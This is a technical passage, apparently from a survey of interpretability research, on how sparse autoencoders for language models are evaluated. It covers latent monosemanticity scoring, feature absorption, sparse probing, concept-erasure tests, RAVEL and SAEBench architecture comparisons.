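The SAEs separate these concepts better than neurons do, but separating concepts isn't the same as having one meaning. A latent whose values were always close to 5 for Socrates and close to 10 for Los Angeles would score 1 on those two concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic. A program that reads the exact value could tell the two concepts apart, but a person who sees only that the latent fired could not.

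Their averages may also favour larger dictionaries simply because latents in those dictionaries tend to fire less often. A latent scores 1 if all its activity falls under one concept, even if it fired on only one text in the whole dataset. Latents that fire rarely may meet this condition by chance.

### Should every latent count equally?

All these methods score latents individually, and researchers then usually average the scores with equal weights. Zhang and Wang object to the averaging. Their argument starts from what an ideal dictionary would look like if people are to explain a model in terms of its latents. They want latents and concepts to match one to one, which gives the first four of their five criteria:

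- Non-redundancy means that no concept has more than one latent.
- Completeness means that every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity means that no latent stands for more than one concept.
- The absence of dead units means that every latent has a concept.
- Per-input sparsity, which doesn't follow from the matching, keeps each explanation short enough to read.

The first four criteria can all hold only if the dictionary is the right size. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, some concepts have no latent or some latents represent several concepts. If it has more, some latents go unused or several represent the same concept. Researchers don't know the right size for real language models, so they can't check the criteria directly.

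The usual structural metrics can stand in for completeness, dead units and sparsity, because those criteria describe the dictionary as a whole. Monosemanticity belongs to single latents and redundancy to pairs, so someone has to decide how to combine the results. Zhang and Wang think the decision should take account of how much each latent contributes to the code. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total:

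$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j(x)}$$

In their SAEs, which have about 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of this total. The top thirty account for 13.0%, and in some SAEs the top ten alone exceed 30%. Yet in an average that weights all latents equally, ten latents out of 4,000 get only 0.25% of the weight. A random sample of 1,000 latents from 65,000, as in SAEBench, has roughly an 86% chance of including none of the top ten.

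#### Dominance-aware scoring

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) considers only latents that fire in at least 80 of the sampled passages. It ranks these latents by average dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples 20 latents from each. For each sampled latent, a language model reads the 20 strongest passages and writes a description of at most 15 words. The remaining passages supply a high, a middle and a low group.

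The judge then receives the description and one passage from each group, without the latent's activation values, and ranks the three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Each latent gets 20 such questions, and its score is the share in which the judge ranks all three correctly. Random ranking would score about 17%.

Ranking is a harder test than predicting whether a latent fires. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped high and middle values. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, an older method that predicts binned values did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. This test favors DAME because swapping high and middle values doesn't change whether the latent fires, which is all that yes-or-no methods measure.

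DAME was applied to more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 latents. The table gives the percentage of perfect rankings. P-anneal is a ReLU SAE with a modified sparsity penalty.

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
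| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

Averaged over all SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁷), but it is only 2.3 points, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. Zhang and Wang call these failures "systematic", which fairly describes the average but doesn't mean that dominant latents are generally uninterpretable.

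The result doesn't seem to come from the choice of judge. Most of the work used Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, but the average deficit persisted on six SAEs when OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, judged them or did both. It also persisted with longer descriptions and among latents matched by how often they fire.

Zhang and Wang also ran a check without a judge. They trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second-best. In 71 of the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents had a significantly smaller gap between the two matches. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed this effect, although JumpReLU had shown none on real models. Zhang and Wang attribute this difference to the training settings they used on the real models, which left JumpReLU SAEs with far too many active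 latents. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't yet shown it by training sparser JumpReLU SAEs on a real language model.

They also worry that sparsity concentrates the code in a few latents instead of breaking it into finer parts. In GPT-2 small, lower L0 was associated with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size. Some of this is arithmetic, since the average active latent has 0.5% of the total when 200 are active and 5% when 20 are, whatever the latents mean.

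#### Redundancy among dominant latents

Dominant latents also tend to have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent, and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs.

Similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar meanings, so Zhang and Wang compared the similarity of latents' decoder directions with the similarity of their written descriptions. The correlation across 95,206 pairs was 0.42. This supports decoder similarity as a measure of similar meaning on average, but the measure could still be far off for any particular pair.

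Some of these pairs show what they call feature sharding, in which two latents fire in different places but add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. For example, an SAE might have one latent for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour elsewhere. Someone explaining the model's behaviour would then attribute it to whichever latent fired and might mistake the context for the cause. About 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent fired almost only where the other did. This pattern is compatible with feature absorption, but absorption alone can't explain it.

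### What a latent does to the output

One such pair comes from an SAE with 65,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only 7 times together, and automated interpretability would rightly give them different descriptions. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions made the word "aim" more likely by similar amounts, and their overall effects on the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.943.

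A high automated interpretability score means that a description predicts when a latent fires on the kind of text sampled. It doesn't show that the language model uses the latent's direction to represent the thing described, or that the direction has a related effect on the model's output. Intruder detection has the same limit, because it also depends only on which texts the latent fires on.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) addresses this by also testing descriptions against outputs. In Paulo and Belrose's summary, the researcher adds the latent's direction to the model's activations, observes how the output changes, and scores a description by how well it predicts that change. The researcher can also use these observations to write the description. For the "Socrates" latent, an input test checks whether it fires on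 texts about Socrates, and an output test checks whether adding its direction makes the model write about him.

A latent can pass either test and fail the other. For example, it might fire reliably on Socrates but mainly make the model more likely to produce a closing quotation mark, so "Socrates" would describe its input well but not its effect. Output tests also have a weakness, because adding a latent's direction where it is normally inactive may push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces.

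A stricter test would replace latent values with predicted ones, as Gao and colleagues did, but predict them from written descriptions instead of token patterns. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this, in 2025, had mostly negative results.

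## How do tests check that latents isolate concepts?

Automated interpretability starts from a latent and looks for a concept that fits it, whereas another group of tests starts from a concept, such as a profession or the first letter of a word, and looks for the latents that carry it. Some of these tests only read latent values, while others change the values and measure the effect on the language model or on a classifier. All of them need texts labelled with the concept, so they examine only a small part of an SAE. For example, the sparse probing test in SAEBench has 35 labelled tasks. With one latent per task, its score depends on at most 35 latents, even if the SAE has 65,000.

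### Sparse probing

Karvonen and colleagues drew the 35 tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, the category and sentiment of product reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of source code, and the topics of news articles. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher encodes up to 128 tokens of each text and averages each latent's value over those tokens.
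2. For each latent, the researcher compares the mean value on texts with the concept to the mean value on texts without it, and keeps the k latents with the largest difference.
3. A logistic regression probe learns from 4,000 labelled texts to answer the question from these k values.
4. The score is the probe's accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with one, two and five latents but focused on one, because a concept is easiest for people to work with when it has a single latent. As a baseline, they gave the probe the activation's channels (its individual numbers) instead of latents. The baseline scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE scored much higher, so the SAEs had gathered into single latents some information that the activation spreads over many channels. But this baseline is easy to beat, because under the superposition hypothesis there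 is no reason to expect a concept to have its own channel. Scores for different architectures, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels fell within a narrow range, so the test distinguishes SAEs from raw channels much better than it distinguishes one SAE from another.

Choosing latents by mean difference is fast, and earlier work found it about as good as more complex methods, but it can pick the wrong latent. Suppose one latent has a value of 30 on a tenth of the nurses' biographies, another has a value of 2 on all of them, and each is zero everywhere else. The first has the larger mean difference, 3 against 2, but a probe using it would miss nine nurses out of ten, while a probe using the second would be perfect. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their older test by training a probe on each latent.

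A high score with one latent shows that the latent tracks the label on this kind of text, but not that it stands for the concept. If most nurses in the dataset are women, a latent for the word "she" would identify nurses fairly well, and so would a latent for hospitals. A low score is harder to interpret, because the concept may occupy several latents, the selection may have failed, or the language model may not represent the concept clearly. Raising k helps to identify the first case, because a jump in accuracy between one latent and five means that the information is in the code but no single latent has all of it.

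### A latent that misses the same words every time

A latent with an excellent probing score can still have systematic gaps. For example, a latent might fire on 950 of 1,000 words that begin with S and on none of 1,000 words that don't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 95% on the first group and 100% on the second, is 97.5%. In a vocabulary where one word in ten begins with S, its ordinary accuracy would be 99.5%. A researcher would reasonably label this latent "starts with S". But if "short" is one of the 50 missed words, the latent may never fire on it, whatever the text, and testing more examples of the word would not average out the error.

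In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a latent in an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and took the activation at the word whose first letter the model had to name. Latent 6510 seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are on S-words) with recall (the share of S-words it fires on). However, the latent did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activation.

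Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

To test whether this affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents and measured how much higher the model still scored the correct letter than the others. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they first removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe direction. The "short" latent had taken over encoding that the word begins with S, which they call feature absorption.

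#### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty whenever one feature implies another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

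| | Encoder template | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, "starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2, "short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

For the word "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, so the latent values are $z_1 = 1-\delta$ and $z_2 = 1$. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The sparsity penalty for this word, however, is proportional to $2-\delta$. Other S-words have the activation $f_1$, and their codes don't depend on $\delta$ at all. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising $\delta$ to 1, at which point the first latent is silent on "short".

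In the proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than one, which SAE training usually prevents. If it is rescaled to length one, the penalty for "short" becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty, but by less. Full absorption also reduces the number of active latents from two to one, which helps explain why SAEs with a fixed L0 show absorption too.

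Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with toy data made from four perpendicular features. An SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

Absorption can also be partial. In one variant where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

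#### Two ways to measure it

To compute the original absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for a letter. A letter can have several, such as separate latents for capital L and lower-case l, which they count as ordinary feature splitting and don't penalise. They add a latent to the main group if it raises the F1 score of a sparse probe by more than 0.03. They then look at words whose first letter the activation probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activate. Such a word counts as absorbed if ablating one other latent changes the model's answer clearly more than ablating any other, and that latent's direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

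"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measured rate probably understates absorption, because the metric ignores cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

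In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. If $p$ is the probe direction, with length one, latent $i$ contributes $c_i = z_i\,(v_i\cdot p)$ to the reading of the letter. When the main latents contribute less than the full amount in the activation, the word's absorption score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

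If the main latents contribute 4 and other latents 6, the word's score is 0.6. SAEBench averages these scores over the words that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better. In the example of the 1,000 S-words, if 50 words were completely absorbed and the rest not at all, the reported score would be 0.95. That score looks good even though the latent misses 50 words, so a researcher who needs a reliable detector also has to check which words it misses.

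The metric is meant to count only gaps that other latents fill. A latent might also fail to activate on "short" because the SAE has lost the letter information, which is a different fault. But SAEBench's published settings require no minimum contribution from the absorbing latents. If the main latents contribute nothing and the others contribute a tiny amount, the formula gives 1, the same score as for complete absorption. An earlier version of the benchmark required the absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the letter reading.

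A bad absorption score shows that latents that seem to have a clear meaning have systematic exceptions. The missing information may still be in the code, and a probe that uses more latents might recover it. A good score shows that absorption is rare for first letters, but it is weak evidence about other hierarchies, such as pig and mammal. A good score can also result from poor training. ReLU SAEs seemed to have little absorption in the first release of SAEBench, but they had the most after the researchers improved the training. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the original result to a high percentage of dead latents, which makes sense because an SAE with no working latent for "short" has nothing to absorb the first letter into.

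### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether the language model would behave differently if a latent had another value, which probing cannot show. It changes one fact about an entity and checks that the others stay the same. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to evaluate interpretability methods in general.

The SAEBench version covers cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. Karvonen and colleagues kept the 500 entities and 90 sentence templates for which the model's answers were most accurate, because an intervention can't change a fact that the model hasn't learned.

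To make the model place Paris in Japan, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies some of Tokyo's latent values into the code for Paris. The decoder turns the edited code back into an activation, which the model uses to complete sentences about Paris. A binary mask, learned from 7,000 examples, determines which latents to copy. Half of the examples train the mask to change the chosen attribute, and the other half train it to leave the other attributes unchanged.

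The cause score measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes, such as the language, stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Copying every latent would produce a high cause score and a low isolation score, and copying none would do the reverse. Both would average about 0.5, so scores near 0.5 are weak evidence of separation. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues used a more flexible method with many more trainable parameters, which scored 0.87.

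A high score shows that some set of latents controls the country with little effect on the language. The set may be large, because the mask can select any number of latents, and the latents in it may not be interpretable. A low score suggests that the attributes share latents, but poor reconstruction can also lower it, since the model receives the decoded activation without the part the SAE missed.

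RAVEL's desired result is also somewhat artificial. If the model computes a city's continent from its country, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia. RAVEL would count that as a failure of isolation, even though the edit directly changed only the country and the new continent follows from it.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests that delete latents and measure the effect on linear classifiers. Both check whether a small set of latents contains the whole concept (completeness) and whether different concepts have different latents (isolation).

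Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes the irrelevant ones. In one version, a classifier is trained to distinguish professors from nurses on data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can learn to use profession, gender or both. The researcher then tests it on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses, where relying on gender causes mistakes.

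To find the latents for gender, the researcher trains a separate probe on gender and gives each latent an attribution score:

$$I_i = (v_i\cdot p)\,(\bar z_i^{\,+}-\bar z_i^{\,-})$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\bar z_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar z_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's mean values on biographies of the two genders. The first factor measures how strongly the latent's decoder direction pushes the probe towards one answer. The second measures how differently the latent fires for the two groups, so a latent that fires equally for both groups scores zero whatever its decoder direction. The researcher sets the latents with the highest absolute scores to zero (usually 20 in SAEBench) and reruns the biased classifier on the balanced set.

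The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.81 and 0.95, the score is 0.21/0.35, or 0.6. The score is negative if the deletion lowers the biased classifier's accuracy.

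A high score means that the deleted latents carried much of the gender information but little of the information about profession. A low score can mean that gender is spread over more than 20 latents, that the same latents carry both concepts, or that attribution identified the wrong latents. After the deletion, SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back so that this error doesn't disturb the classifier. Any gender information in the error therefore remains, however good the latents are.

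The original SHIFT method relied on a person to judge what each latent means. In the concept-erasure paper, Karvonen and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a substitute and kept only the latents it considered relevant. SCR scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench later dropped the judge to save time and avoid its biases. The correlation is fairly good evidence that the filter makes little difference to how SAEs compare, but weaker evidence that the latents have the right meaning, because the judge agreed only moderately with human labels. Its agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

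### Deleting one profession at a time

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide, and such datasets are scarce. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any dataset whose texts fall into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories.

The researcher trains a probe for each of five classes, such as dentists, and uses attribution to find the latents that push each probe most strongly towards its class. The researcher then zeroes the latents for one class at a time and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. For each class, the drop in the other probes' accuracy is averaged and subtracted from the drop in that class's own probe, and the score is the average of these differences. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the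 other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the difference for dentists is 23 points.

A high TPP score requires both completeness and isolation, but a low one doesn't show which is missing. A loss of 5 points for dentists and none for the other professions gives the same result as a loss of 25 for dentists and 20 for the others. In the first case, the deleted latents are specific to dentists but hold little of the information about them. In the second, they hold a lot of it but also hold information about the other professions. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by looking at the two averages before subtracting.

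As a basic check on both tests, Karvonen and colleagues measured SAEs at several points in training. A measure of quality should at least score fully trained SAEs higher than half-trained ones. Scores generally rose during training, with most of the gain coming early. After 10% of training, SCR had reached 85% of its final value on average. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had reached 80% of their final TPP score by then, while ReLU SAEs took 31% of training to reach 80%.

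### Why zeroing is stricter than steering

A researcher can also change a model's behaviour by steering, which moves the model's activations up or down along a latent's direction, using a value the latent would not normally have. Steering can succeed even when the chosen latents capture only a small part of the concept.

Suppose ten latents each contribute 1 unit to a classifier's reading of gender. Setting two of them to zero lowers the total from 10 to 8, so the classifier still has most of the signal. If the researcher instead gives those two latents negative values that contribute −5 units each, the total falls to 8 − 10 = −2, and the classifier's answer may reverse even though the two latents originally held only a fifth of the information. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose zeroing for SCR and TPP, because it removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents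 that carry it.

However, this strictness can penalise an SAE whose latents are clear but narrow. It might have separate latents for "she", "her", "Mrs" and many women's names, so deleting 20 of them would leave much of the gender signal in place. Whether this is a defect depends on the user. A person finding a concept by hand needs a short list of latents, while an automated method might cope with hundreds. In SAEBench, the relative performance of the architectures stayed the same when the number of deleted latents varied between 5 and 50, but changed at 500.

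### Unlearning

The unlearning test uses steering to make a model fail questions on one subject while still answering questions on others. In SAEBench, the subject is hazardous biology. The researcher measures how often each latent fires on specialist text and on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, discards the latents that fire too often on the articles, and selects from the rest those that fire most often on the specialist text. Whenever a selected latent fires, the intervention replaces its value with a negative one.

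The researcher then gives the model multiple-choice questions on the target subject and on unrelated subjects such as geography and American history. The test includes only questions that the original model answered correctly for every ordering of the options, which removes most lucky guesses. Karvonen and colleagues tried several settings for each SAE, discarded those that left accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and reported the lowest accuracy on the target subject among the remaining settings.

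A good result shows that a few latents give fairly selective control over the answers. It doesn't show that those latents contain all the relevant knowledge, for the same reason as in the gender example. It also doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge, since a different kind of question might still elicit it. The score comes from the best of several settings, so it measures the SAE's best performance.

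A poor unlearning score may have little to do with how well the SAE separates concepts. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. Unlearning scores were close to zero for every dictionary size at the latest layer they examined in each of two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of their question sets for a fall in accuracy to mean much.

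### Building a better dictionary from labels

When an SAE fails one of these tests, it may be unclear whether any sparse dictionary could have passed. Makelov and colleagues addressed this by building their benchmark dictionary from labels, for the task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. Each sentence has three attributes: the name that occurs twice, the name that occurs once (the recipient) and the order in which they appear. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, the dictionary contains the vector

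$$u_{a=v} = \text{mean activation when } a=v \;-\; \text{mean activation overall}$$

An activation is then approximately the overall mean plus three of these vectors, one for each attribute. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researcher subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Anna. When Makelov and colleagues made such edits, more than 80% of the model's answers matched those it gave when they replaced the activation directly. This shows that a sparse and controllable dictionary for the task exists, so the SAEs' poorer performance isn't due to how GPT-2 small represents the sentences.

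SAEs trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more latents to have a detectable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task sentences with decoder directions fixed at random values. These gave much less control than normal SAEs trained on the same sentences, but about as much as the general-text SAEs. This is a poor result for the general-text SAEs, but they were early and not extensively tuned, and most had an L0 between 2 and 12.

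The benchmark also showed which concepts the SAEs had missed. One attention component in the model represents both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either has a similar effect on the answer. SAEs trained there found latents for many of the recipients' names but for few of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, so Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank the recipients' vectors. As they did this, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names. They call this problem feature occlusion, where an SAE can miss a concept the model uses because the same activation contains a slightly stronger one.

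Matching this dictionary would be strong evidence that an SAE is useful for the task, because the attributes are what a person would want to read or edit. Falling short is harder to interpret, because the SAE might divide the sentences in a different but equally valid way. The method is also hard to extend to other tasks, since someone has to understand each task well enough to choose its attributes. Makelov and colleagues found that this choice strongly affected the dictionary's quality.

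### Board games as an answer key

The rules of a board game determine the position after every move, so a computer can label any number of examples. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one in chess and one in Othello. The chess model outputs a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations.

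For chess, there are 768 basic properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as a white knight on f3. The researchers tested SAEs against them in two ways:

- Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores. It is 1 if every property has its own perfect latent.
- Board reconstruction first finds, in 1,000 games, the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property. In 1,000 other games, it then predicts that a property is present whenever any of its latents fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

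The two measures differ in how they treat a latent for a common arrangement of several pieces. Whenever it fires, it correctly indicates where each of those pieces is, but it misses the same pieces in other arrangements. It therefore helps board reconstruction more than coverage. The best scores were as follows:

| Measure | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
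|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs found something the models had learned. The probes' scores show that the models represent nearly all the piece positions, so the low coverage is a failure of the SAEs. The codes still contained most of the information, but reading it required several latents together, and few combinations of piece and square had a single reliable latent.

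The reconstruction scores may be somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues point out that if pieces on their starting squares count, board reconstruction reaches 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Many pieces stay where they began, especially early in a game, so latents that track only how far the game has progressed could predict much of the board.

Even in a game, researchers have a complete set of correct answers only for the position of the pieces. In the board-game paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic properties of chess, such as whether a piece is pinned, which they chose from their own knowledge of the game and from earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. Low coverage of a strategic property may mean that the model doesn't represent it. An SAE's score also doesn't increase when a latent captures a pattern that the model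 uses but the researchers didn't list.

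## Do good structural scores predict good functional scores?

Structural scores help identify an SAE design that is clearly worse than the others, but they are a poor guide to which of the better designs is best. If they reliably predicted functional scores, researchers could skip most of the evaluation work. On a single consumer graphics card, SAEBench computes an SAE's structural scores in 9 minutes and runs all eight of its evaluations in about 110 minutes.

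### Seven architectures on the same data

SAEBench is also the broadest comparison of the two kinds of score. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a later layer of Pythia-160M. They used the six architectures described earlier and P-anneal, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the scores should come mostly from the SAEs' design. The results below are for the largest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B unless stated otherwise.

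At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences almost disappeared, and only P-anneal and ReLU still scored lower.

This ranking would lead a researcher to pass over Matryoshka SAEs, which, at an L0 between 40 and 200, had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Karvonen and colleagues put the margin at 30–40% on some of these, notably absorption and SCR. At a higher L0, the Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest. Gated SAEs scored better than P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but consistently worse on absorption.

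The structural ranking predicted functional scores better for ReLU SAEs. They had the worst loss recovered, and every other architecture also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But the largest ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best on one-latent probing. This exception is weaker evidence than the Matryoshka result because the probing scores are close together.

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma, but Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly, which would make SCR a poor test of any SAE trained on it. The advantage might also depend on the language model for some other reason, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

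*C²R* offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only the training loss. It adds a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, and the penalty grows with how strongly the two latents fire across a batch. At the same dictionary size and L0, SAEs trained with this penalty had less absorption and splitting than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Their loss recovered, KL divergence, automated interpretability and RAVEL scores were about the same or slightly better. Reconstruction and L0 alone would therefore have shown little of the improvement in absorption and splitting.

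Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption in this comparison but reconstructed worse. Doubling the weight of the *C²R* penalty from 5 to 10 reduced absorption further but began to harm reconstruction. It seems that training can remove some absorption without harming reconstruction, but that removing more does harm it, at least with these methods.

### Dictionary size and L0 move the scores apart

Adding latents improves some scores and worsens others. The best L0 also depends on the metric, as the table of SAEBench results shows.

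| Metric | Effect of a larger dictionary | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | High |
| Automated interpretability | Improves | Often low |
| Absorption | Worsens, but only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Worsens for most architectures, improves for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| TPP | Worsens in the Gemma Scope SAEs | Above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Moderate |

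In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability improve with dictionary size, while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse. This holds for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline. When a concept is spread over more latents, deleting 20 latents removes less of it. The decline should be smaller for a Matryoshka SAE, because its smaller nested dictionaries need general latents.

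They also considered a simpler explanation, that deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They repeated the test with between 5 and 500 deletions, and most architectures still did worse at the larger size. But each comparison deleted the same number of latents from both dictionaries, so the share was still smaller in the larger one. A better control would delete the same share from each, such as 20 latents from an SAE with 16,000 and 80 from one with 65,000. It is also unclear whether Matryoshka is the only exception. It is according to the paper's text, but according to one figure caption ReLU also improves, from the lowest scores of any architecture.

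L0 affects scores enough to create a false advantage. If a researcher tests an old design at an L0 of 40 and a new one at 150, the new design will probably score better on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP even if it is no improvement. Comparing designs across a range of L0 values, as with the sparsity-fidelity frontier, avoids this problem. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 for a single SAE that will be used for many purposes.

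### Why Gao and colleagues found more agreement

In 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally scored better on both structural and functional metrics. As they added latents, the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less, one-latent probes became more accurate, token patterns explained the latents better, and deleting a latent affected fewer outputs.

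This is compatible with the SAEBench results, because the two groups mostly agree where they measured similar things. Both found that larger dictionaries reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues did not test absorption or the deletion of whole concepts, where larger dictionaries do worse.

Their tests also barely penalise splitting. If a punctuation latent splits into separate latents for each punctuation mark, each new latent is easier to describe with a token pattern, and deleting one probably affects fewer outputs. A one-latent probe for punctuation would get worse, but the average over 61 datasets could still rise if the larger dictionary also gained good latents for other concepts. A test that deletes a fixed number of latents to remove a concept is much more sensitive to the split.

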